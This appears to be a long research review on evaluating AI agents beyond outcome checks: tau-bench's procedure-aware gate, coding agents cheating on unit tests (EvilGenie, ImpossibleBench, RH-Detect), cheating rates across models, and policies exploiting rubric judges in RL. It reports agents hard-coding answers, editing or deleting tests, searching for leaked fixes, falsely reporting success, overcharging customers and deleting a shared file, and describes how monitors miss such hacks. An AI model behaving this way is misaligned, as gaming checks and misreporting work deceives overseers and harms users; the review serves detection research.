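| Intent adherence (intent) | Did it respect the customer's stated wishes? | Offers a transfer after the customer has refused one |
| Question fulfilment (qf) | Did it answer every direct question, or explain why not? | Transfers the customer with a question still unanswered |

A success counts only if the episode passes all six:

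$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc}\cdot I_{pf}\cdot I_{ec}\cdot I_{df}\cdot I_{intent}\cdot I_{qf}$$

U is tau-bench's own result and each I is the result of one check, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so any single violation cancels the success. Cao and colleagues call the overall method procedure-aware evaluation. They call a success that fails the gate a corrupt success, which is an outcome-only pass.

The gate can only change a tau-bench pass to a fail, so it can't correct cases where tau-bench fails good work. TinyV, by contrast, re-examined only rejected answers.

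The judge needs the tool record because an agent's account of its work is unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 public runs on τ²-bench, of which 1,730 had failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent falsely reported success. A process evaluator that read only the agent's messages could easily mistake these failures for successes.

### An episode that fails the gate

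In one airline task, a customer who is a regular member says she is a Gold member and demands compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5, as the agent, asks for her details and offers her a $50 certificate "as a Gold member" before checking anything. It then looks up the flight, which is delayed, and her profile, which lists her membership as "regular". It explains the compensation rules but does not correct her claim.

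The customer asks to speak to someone more senior. The agent transfers her to a human colleague with a summary in which it describes her as a Gold member and asks the colleague to consider an exception.

Tau-bench required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged. The agent did both, so U is 1. The judge failed the episode on data faithfulness because the agent's summary contradicts the profile. This sets the data faithfulness factor to zero, which makes U′ zero regardless of the other checks.

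The judge was right, but the harm is less certain than Cao and colleagues suggest. They write that the human agent would grant the Gold-level compensation, but an agent who opened the same profile would see the mistake.

The database check is especially weak on tasks like this one, where the correct outcome is no change, because an agent passes if it fails to complete a change for any reason. Of the eight episodes the paper describes in detail, five passed with an unchanged database. In one, Mistral quoted $1,197 as the total price of business-class seats for three passengers, when that was the price for one. The customer agreed, but the conversation ended before Mistral changed anything.

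An agent can also break the rules while making the right change. Another customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, and Mistral then charged $209. The final database matched the expected one, which records the correct upgrade but not what the customer agreed to.

### How many successes fail

| Domain and agent | Success rate | After the gate | Share of successes that fail the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
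| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Retail, Kimi | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Retail, Mistral | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

The scores before the gate are not unusual. Inspect Evals, an open collection of benchmark implementations, reports that GPT-5 scores 0.825 in the retail domain and 0.58 in the airline domain.

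The gate reverses the order of Mistral and Kimi in retail. In the airline domain, Kimi was already ahead. Wrong accusations by the judge are unlikely to explain the reversal. If a share w of its flags were wrong for both models, their corrected retail scores would be equal when

$$0.27 + 0.34\,w = 0.16 + 0.52\,w$$

which gives w ≈ 0.61. So about 61% of the flags would have to be wrong before Mistral drew level.

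The gate lowers consistency even more. GPT-5 succeeded in all four trials on 58% of retail tasks, but passed the gate in all four trials on only 24%. For Mistral, the share fell from 46% to 3%.

The size of these drops depends partly on the number of checks. An agent that passed each of six independent checks 95% of the time would pass all six only 74% of the time. The gate also treats all violations alike. Charging a customer three times the agreed amount cancels a success, and so does Kimi's statement that passengers cannot modify basic economy tickets, which omitted an exception for cabin upgrades. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. Without that weighting, a gated score of 0.16 does not show that the other 84% of customers were harmed.

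False claims about policy or data accounted for 65% of the errors the judge found in Kimi's successful airline episodes, 55% in Mistral's and 35% in GPT-5's. GPT-5 more often broke the rules through its decisions, such as offering unauthorised compensation or making unnecessary transfers. These figures cover only episodes that passed the database check. Most forbidden changes to the records would have failed that check, so the figures are a poor measure of how often agents attempt such changes.

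### Evidence from a check written in code

When a rule requires a particular look-up, evaluators can test whether an agent followed it without having a language model read each transcript. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studies episodes in which the agent skips a check that the policy requires but still reaches the correct outcome. For example, an agent might cancel a ticket that happens to be eligible for cancellation without looking up when the customer booked it.

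*PolicyGuide* (2026) used fixed code to search for such cases in successful episodes. An ordinary agent made 25.4% of completed changes in the airline domain and 47.6% in retail without first doing a required look-up. These figures are not directly comparable with the gate's results because they are percentages of changes, not episodes, and cover only one type of violation. But they support the main finding that many successful episodes include a broken rule, and they don't depend on GPT-5's judgement of each transcript.

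The same paper compares two ways to prevent violations. A guard that checks one action at a time did not reduce the share of changes with a missing look-up, which was 32.5% in the airline domain and 47.3% in retail. Guiding the agent through the whole workflow lowered it to 15.6% and 34.7%.

Newer models still break rules to finish tasks. In one human-resources task in *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of long workplace instructions, the rules required the agent to pause and refer a case to someone else. GPT-5.5 had retrieved every fact needed to determine this, but in each trial the researchers examined, it processed the employee's departure anyway. Its final report presented this as completing the required steps.

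### How far to trust the judge

Cao and colleagues tested the judge in three ways. In the first, whenever the judge reported an unnecessary or forbidden action, a program looked for any action by the agent that was not on the task's list of expected actions. It found one for about 90% of the reports. This is weak confirmation, because an action can be missing from the list and still be legitimate.

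In the second test, the researchers manually reviewed 150 randomly chosen assessments and confirmed 134 of them (89.3%). In the third, they read all 131 airline successes that had failed the gate. They upheld the failure in 30 of 32 cases for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral, so the judge's precision was between 93.8% and 95.2%.

Precision does not measure how many violations the judge missed. The three agents had about 296 successes on 50 airline tasks with four trials each. Around 165 of those successes passed the gate, and the paper reports no systematic review of them. If one in five contained a violation, the share of airline successes with a real violation would be 53% instead of 42%. Reading a random sample of the approved episodes would give an estimate of how many violations were missed. The full review also left out retail, where Kimi and Mistral changed places.

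Missed violations matter more because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models under test, and it may be lenient towards its own way of working. Its similar precision for all three agents suggests that it does not flag the other two unfairly, but leniency towards itself would appear as missed violations, which precision does not measure. GPT-5's lead is therefore less certain than the reversal between Mistral and Kimi, which doesn't involve GPT-5. A judge from another developer could easily test this on the same transcripts.

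The judge also saw the expected outcome of each task, and some of tau-bench's expected outcomes are wrong. A wrong reference could lead the judge to overlook real errors, as in Yeadon and colleagues' experiments.

The human review has faults too. The reviewers knew that the judge had flagged every case, which may have made them more inclined to agree. They also contradicted themselves. In separate episodes of the same task, GPT-5 and Mistral both told a customer that she could not add insurance after booking, but the paper calls this correct for GPT-5 and a fabricated restriction for Mistral.

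The $69 upgrade is another example. Mistral gave the original fare as $131, which the paper calls an invention because the customer had paid $161. But the new fare was $340, and the $209 charge is the difference between $340 and $131, so Mistral seems to have had the right baseline. Its actual mistake was to use a guess of $200 for the new fare instead of looking it up. Charging $209 was still a violation because the customer had not agreed to it, but the paper's explanation is wrong. Someone using such explanations to repair an agent would try to fix the wrong fault.

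### What the disagreements revealed about tau-bench

Some of the flagged episodes exposed faults in the benchmark. The clearest example is a task in which a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a basic economy ticket, which the policy does not allow. She then asks to change the flight and add insurance, and the agent should refuse both.

GPT-5 refused all three of the simulated customer's requests. It also tried to transfer her after she had said she did not want this, which is a real violation. It then found her a new flight for $186, which the policy allows, and she accepted. But her acceptance message also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 had no turn left to make the booking. The database stayed unchanged, and the episode passed.

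GPT-5 would have failed the task if it had made the booking. The task's designers had considered that an agent might refuse, or might break the rules by cancelling or changing the reservation, but not that it might make a new booking. Two of the task's outcome checks also conflict. A new booking satisfies the plain-language criteria, which require only that the agent leave the original reservation alone, but it fails the database comparison, which rejects any change. When outcome checks disagree like this, the task needs repair before anyone uses its result as a reward.

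Mistral passed the same task but behaved much worse. It invented a flight, then offered a forbidden cancellation with a $100 certificate. The customer accepted, but the simulator again ended the conversation before the agent could act. The database check therefore passed both agents, although the other was about to make a permitted booking and Mistral was about to break the policy.

Cao and colleagues attribute GPT-5's missing booking to the simulator, but they treat the same kind of ending in two Mistral episodes as a sign that Mistral systematically fails to carry out promised actions. The transcripts do not support that interpretation, because Mistral had no chance to act either. The simulator therefore caused some of the recorded failures of execution consistency.

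The simulated customer's error rate varies by domain. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% in retail (12% critical) and 16% (6% critical) in a telecom domain where the environment constrains the customer more tightly. In a newer banking domain, *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. It defined critical errors as those that can prevent a correct agent from succeeding, so its count may leave out errors that let a bad agent pass. The τ²-bench review instructions used by *SEATauBench* (2026) do include a category for customer errors that help the agent succeed inappropriately.

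Other audits have found more ordinary faults. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that errors in the data limited scores to roughly 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. It also found that 31 of 50 airline instructions and 53 of 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail, such as which of several credit cards to use. A cleaned version of the airline domain, described on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. Some of the removed tasks had answer keys that required the agent to break the policy, for example by cancelling a flight it was not allowed to cancel. An agent that follows the rules fails such a task, and the gate cannot restore its score.

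These faults can make agents look much less capable than they are. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found that errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks had made the benchmark underestimate by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeed in five out of five attempts. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks in *𝜏³-Bench*, partly in response to outside audits.

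Correcting the tasks will not settle every disagreement, because the policy itself can be ambiguous. In the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of how that model handled customers who wanted to change basic economy flights. The policy forbids such changes but allows cabin upgrades, so the model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. Tau-bench scored this as a failure because its answer key called for a refusal. Each step followed the written rules but led to a result the rules were meant to prevent, so a process evaluator could reasonably pass or fail it. When Anthropic revised the policy to explicitly rule out every route to a change, the model stopped using the loophole.

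## Coding agents that pass the tests by cheating

Unit tests are the usual outcome evaluator for code, and a coding agent can often read or even change them. It can cheat by copying the expected answers into its program, altering the tests, or writing code that works only on the tested inputs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) introduces a benchmark where such cheating is easy, and compares three ways of detecting it.

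### Three detectors on the same problems

The benchmark has 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. An agent has ten minutes to solve each one, working in a folder that contains the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases with their expected outputs, and a script that runs the tests. The agent can read, edit and run everything in the folder. The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

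One detector is a set of hidden tests, for which the researchers secretly held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Hidden tests judge only the result, so they are a second outcome evaluator. A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one is suspicious. Another detector is a language-model judge, a process evaluator that reads the problem and the finished program and decides whether the program is a legitimate attempt. The last detector is a simple check for changes to the test files.

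Gabor and colleagues sorted bad behaviour into the following categories.

| Category | What the agent does | Counts as reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers | Stores the answers to known test inputs, or reads them from the test file | Yes |
| Changed tests | Edits the test cases or the script that runs them | Yes |
| Partial heuristic | Solves small inputs by brute force and returns 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right | No, but misaligned |
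| Deleted tests | Removes the test files after passing | No, but misaligned |

The heuristics are the hardest to classify. An agent that can't solve a problem may reasonably submit its best partial attempt, but if that attempt passes every test, it earns the same reward as a real solution.

### Why nine problems needed separate treatment

In nine of the 154 problems, the tests are faulty. Some reject valid answers, as the over-strict tests described earlier do, and others contradict the problem statement. One problem asks for any pair of whole numbers that meets a condition. For the input 1, every pair of the form (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent is very unlikely to pass without copying that answer.

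The three agents hard-coded answers in 9 of their 27 runs on these ambiguous problems, compared with 4 of their 435 runs on the other 145 problems. Combining the two groups would overstate how often the agents cheat when an honest solution can pass. The faulty problems are also harmful in training, because an honest rollout receives no reward and a hard-coded one receives the full reward.

### What the hidden tests caught and missed

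For the unambiguous problems, the researchers' percentages correspond to these numbers of runs, with all three agents combined.

| Verdict on the program | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests only | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Hard-coded answers or changed tests | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Partial heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Deleted tests | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Human reviewers read the programs that any detector had flagged as possible reward hacking, and the heuristics that had passed every test. They read only 27 cases, including some on ambiguous problems, so most of the 25 heuristics that failed the visible tests were labeled only by GPT-5. The researchers spot-checked some unflagged programs and assumed the rest were legitimate.

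Nine programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Four of them were legitimate, but three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Each of these four failed only one hidden test, so a rule that required two failures would have cleared them all, though it might also have cleared some of the cheats.

Hidden tests also miss bad programs. Eight programs passed the visible tests without solving the problem, and the hidden tests caught five of them. The other three, all heuristics written by Claude Code, passed the hidden tests too because the problem's test cases covered the possible inputs poorly.

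Hidden tests are good at exposing memorised answers, which are useless on new inputs. They are worse at exposing a program that is wrong only occasionally. If a program fails on a share e of the kind of inputs that the tests contain, its chance of passing h independent hidden tests is

$$(1-e)^h$$

With e = 5% and ten hidden tests, that is about 60%. Because the hidden tests are a random part of the original suite, they also share its gaps. Gabor and colleagues suggest having a strong model write more thorough tests, but such tests are often defective, so they would need checking.

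### How well the judge did

On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 as a judge had no known misses and raised one false alarm, when it labeled a legitimate program a heuristic because it contained an adjustable parameter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors on these problems.

This result is less certain than it looks. The researchers tested the judges on 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code, which contained only 12 cases of reward hacking, including those on ambiguous problems. The two agents hard-coded answers in only four runs on unambiguous problems, and a judge that missed half of such programs would still catch all four about 6% of the time. A program that fooled every detector would probably also have escaped human review.

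On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly reported two hacks and missed two real ones. Both misses were on a problem that asks for positive integers but has a test that expects 0 as one of them. The agents added a special rule to pass that test, which could look like an honest mistake to GPT-5 because it did not see the tests. Showing it the tests might help, but the judge might then treat a wrong test as correct, as happened when Yeadon and colleagues gave judges wrong answers to physics problems.

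The check for edited files flagged six runs on unambiguous problems, all by Gemini. In five, Gemini had deleted the test files after passing, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had changed the test script to fix what it had identified as an input-handling error, and had also removed the time limit. The researchers count this run as reward hacking, but its program was correct and also passed the original script. The check therefore found no wrong programs. It is still useful because a judge that reads only the finished program cannot detect that tests were edited or deleted.

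### Cheating in runs that fail

An agent can cheat and still fail the tests. Claude Code hard-coded answers in three runs on unambiguous problems, but only for some of the test cases, and two of the three programs failed the visible tests. It often went on to attempt a real solution. Of the 36 programs that used hacks or heuristics, 27 failed the visible tests.

A monitor that examines only passing runs would miss all 27. A monitor that looks only for disagreement between evaluators would also miss them, because the tests and the judge both reject these programs. Failed cheating earns no reward, so training does not directly reinforce it. But it can show that a policy is trying to cheat before it has learned to succeed, so a sample of failed runs is worth reading.

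### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests so that an honest solution fails, which avoids having to decide case by case whether a program cheats. One version alters a single expected value, so that a test might require 3 where the task description implies 2. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. They did this for 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the repair tasks, they discarded any altered test suite that the original correct fix could pass.

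The researchers told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. They counted any pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one altered value.

A pass shows that the program violates the description, but not why the agent wrote it that way. Descriptions of real software issues can be vague, and an agent may take an odd test as a clarification. That could explain part of the 76%, though it is a weaker explanation when two tests contradict each other. Gabor and colleagues add that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, even though the agents had instructions not to.

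Models may also be more likely to cheat in some ways than in others. GPT-5 hard-coded answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems in EvilGenie, whereas its cheating rate on the impossible contest problems was around 0% with similar tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to hard-code an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong. Nine problems are too few to test this properly.

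Zhong and colleagues knew which runs had cheated, so they could measure how many a judge missed. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems. On the repair tasks, which involve many files, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one missed case, an agent had to stop a database tool from using outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent followed the test and justified this as backward compatibility, which the judge accepted. Judges' strong results in EvilGenie may therefore not extend beyond short programs.

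### Making cheating harder or less tempting

Zhong and colleagues also tested several ways to reduce cheating. Hiding the tests lowered it almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance and stopped them from cheating by editing tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly that way, but agents could still write special cases into their programs.

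Instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on contest problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated in more than 85% of cases when instructed to implement the description and pass all the tests, but in only 1% when instructed to stop and report any flawed test. With the latter instruction, o3 still cheated in 33% of cases. On the repair tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

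Another option is to let the agent end a run by flagging the task for human attention. When the researchers allowed this, GPT-5's cheating rate on repair tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small drop in performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. In training, flagging would need its own reward rules. If flagging a task earns no more reward than failing it, training gives the policy little incentive to flag, and if it earns too much, the policy may flag tasks it could solve.

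Prompts also fail to fully prevent cheating on other kinds of task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Explicit prohibitions and warnings lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the stricter prompts.

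### Detection across many datasets

*EvilGenie* and *ImpossibleBench* each evaluate judges on a narrow range of tasks. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets with different labels and formats into one with 92,761 entries. They sorted the cheating into six categories, from padding an answer with words that raise its score to overwriting the code that calculates the reward.

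Their main experiments use 5,021 responses, about half of them hacks, from six of the datasets. The researchers gave each response to six language models with no special training in detection and asked each model for the probability that the response was reward hacking. They measured the results mainly by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hack receives a higher score than a randomly chosen clean response, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

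The table shows the five models that covered all six datasets. MALT and Patronus TRACE are the two datasets in which agents use tools over many turns.

| Detector | AUROC | Clean responses flagged | Accuracy on MALT and Patronus TRACE | Accuracy on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
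| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four stronger detectors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the tool-use datasets, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. This matches the gap that Zhong and colleagues found between contest problems and repair tasks. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in length, type of hack and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause.

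The overall scores are probably too optimistic for monitoring real agents. About 85% of the responses come from datasets whose creators deliberately prompted models to produce the hacks, which may make them more obvious than hacks that arise in training. About 73% come from two datasets of short tasks whose labels no human checked. Hacks are also much rarer in practice than in the test set. Qwen 3.5 Flash's figures imply that it caught about 90% of the hacks, but if only 2% of responses were hacks, about a third of its flags would be correct.

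What the detector reads matters as well. Removing the agent's written reasoning raised the AUROC of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set of responses. With only the reasoning, Qwen 3.5 Flash fell to 0.645, so most of the evidence was in what the agents did and produced. (A later section covers detectors that use a model's internal activity or cut its reasoning short.)

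Training a detector had mixed results. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. It rose from 0.745 to 0.984 on a dataset of code and literary questions, but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks. The trained detector also became more confident in some of its mistakes. After training on multiple-choice questions about reward hacking, it scored 0.999 on new questions of that kind but 0.492 on written responses, no better than guessing. A detector's score on data like its training data is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a new training environment.

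### How often current models cheat

The AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the most recent broad comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's reward-hacking test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The test covers ordinary agent tasks as well as coding and uses a broad definition of cheating. In one case, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using.

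The table combines rates from Gray Swan with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
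| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates depend on how tempting and difficult the scenarios are, so they do not predict how often a model cheats in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

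A low cheating rate on a fixed benchmark can also be misleading. In EvilGenie, newer Anthropic models cheated less often than older ones, but they also solved more of the problems, leaving fewer where cheating would help. Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, chose 20 harder tasks from three large software projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, and removed every copy of the official fixes from the agents' environment. He searched the records of each run for attempts to find a fix instead of working it out. Eight of the nine models made such attempts, mostly on tasks that models solve only some of the time. The two tasks without any attempts were simple. One was to correct an email address in a file header, and the other was to add a label to an image format.

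The models differed widely. On nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash searched for the answer in eight and Kimi-K2.7-Code in none. These figures exclude a tenth task, an FFmpeg build problem, because searching the system's installed software is a normal part of solving it. Gui's count may still include some innocent searches, since programmers often look through installed libraries for other reasons. He did not test any GPT models.

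Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with agents cheating more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible because the agents faced different obstacles. In Gui's tasks, agents could search for the fix instead of solving a hard problem. In *ImpossibleBench*, solving the problem did not help, and an agent often had to understand the code well before it could satisfy a false test.

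None of the searches in Gui's study could succeed, so test results alone would not have revealed them. A process evaluator would have to read the agent's actions as well as its final code to detect them. Gui suspects that the models learned to search in training environments that accidentally included the answers. If so, removing those answers before training would be an important precaution. The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, searched outside the project only on the build problem. In Ren and colleagues' mathematics tests, the same model took more shortcuts than its predecessor, so a model's honesty on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

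## Comparing the judge used in training with a panel of other judges

Hidden tests can expose a cheating coding agent because the agent cannot see them. Open-ended questions in medicine or science have no such tests and often no answer key, so the reward usually comes from a language model that judges the response. The closest thing to a hidden test is another judge whose scores never enter the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on one judge's scores and used three stronger judges to find out how much of the improvement was real.

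### Training on one judge and measuring with three

A rubric in this study is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. The judge marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0). All the weights w in these datasets are positive, so the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the policy's responses to 300 test prompts. The panel used the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge, so any difference in reward comes from the judges.

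Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's responses.

| Training judge | Domain | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
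| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Each row adds up to about 100%, so the last two columns are shares of all judgements. The weak judge's false positive rate among the criteria that the panel rejects is therefore higher than 10.3% or 19.8%.

### The exploitation rate

To follow the policy's use of these errors, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of them that all three panel members reject:

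$$\text{ExploitationRate}(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}\,J^{(t)}_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}}$$

N is 1 if the training judge newly credits criterion k for prompt i, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. A criterion that splits the panel does not count as exploited, so the researchers treat their rates as lower bounds.

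| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stays between 15% and 21% | stays between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close together. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the weak medical judge, showed the same pattern as the smaller policy, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

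The exploitation rate can rise without the policy exploiting the judge more. Suppose that 100 newly credited criteria include 60 real improvements and 40 mistakes. If the real improvements later fall to 20 and the mistakes stay at 40, the rate rises from 40% to 67%, almost exactly the medical result. A criterion that the judge credits, drops and credits again also counts as new, so random variation contributes to the rate. The rate is best read together with the two reward curves, which confirm the problem here because the training reward kept growing after the panel's had stopped.

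Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, show the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its peak score of 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact figures could differ in a repeat.

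### Why the judges gave wrong credit

GPT-5.4 described the reason for each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four runs, and the researchers grouped the descriptions. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a drug and its dose, and the response gives only the drug |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning about pregnancy, and the judge infers one from general advice to see a doctor |
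| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a particular test, and the response mentions testing in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect basic limits of marking by rubric rather than the weaknesses of one model. OpenAI made both judges, however, which might also explain the similarity. If Mahmoud and colleagues are right, the panel probably makes some of the same mistakes, and comparing judges would not reveal them. The panel's members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but all three could still make the same errors.

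### Planting a known bias in the judge

One way around an imperfect reference is to create the judge's error deliberately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a rubric judge's score:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here b is 1 if a response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, explicit self-praise and a fixed output format. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the biased score and recorded the clean score separately. The clean score can still contain the judge's natural biases, but the difference between the two scores comes entirely from the planted bias.

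The researchers date the start of hacking to the first step at which the average gap between the scores exceeds a threshold and the planted feature is common among the high-scoring responses. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for these two conditions and used the starting step that came up most often. Six of the eight runs showed hacking.

| Planted bias | Start on VerInstruct (following instructions) | Start on HealthBench (medical) |
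|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |
| Output format | step 301 | no hacking |
| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | no hacking | step 68 |

To explain the differences, Wang, Hao and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which compares how often good and poor responses have the feature. A value above 1 means that the feature is associated with good responses. The ratio was 0.53 and 0.57 for the two self-praise runs, which began hacking latest, and between 0.91 and 1.09 for the three that began earliest. This may be because training on good responses also reinforces whatever features happen to accompany them. Six runs is a small sample for such a pattern, but the order also held when the researchers changed α to 0.3 or 1.0.

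After hacking began, the feature usually spread quickly, becoming at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The format bias was slower. Qwen3-4B produced the required format in only 66% of attempts even when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A bias can therefore be present for hundreds of steps before the policy exploits it, so a short trial run may miss it.

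The damage also appeared on ordinary benchmarks. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The other two hacked medical policies finished slightly above the untrained model, so hacking had prevented most of the gain.

### Detecting the planted biases

Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could tell from the training records when hacking began. The agent saw the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compared early and late responses, proposed a feature that might be earning reward, counted how often it occurred, and narrowed down the step at which it began to spread.

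The best version found hacking in all six runs and missed the reference step by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the feature spread so gradually that the starting point is uncertain by about 140 steps. General-purpose Claude Code agents also found all six but timed them less accurately. Two monitors that examined each step in isolation missed all three medical runs. A kind closing phrase looks harmless in a single response and becomes evidence of hacking only when thousands of later responses end the same way.

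Since all six runs contained hacking, these results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking. Each run also had a single planted bias with a large bonus, which is probably easier to identify than several small biases that arise naturally.

### Earlier work with ensembles of reward models

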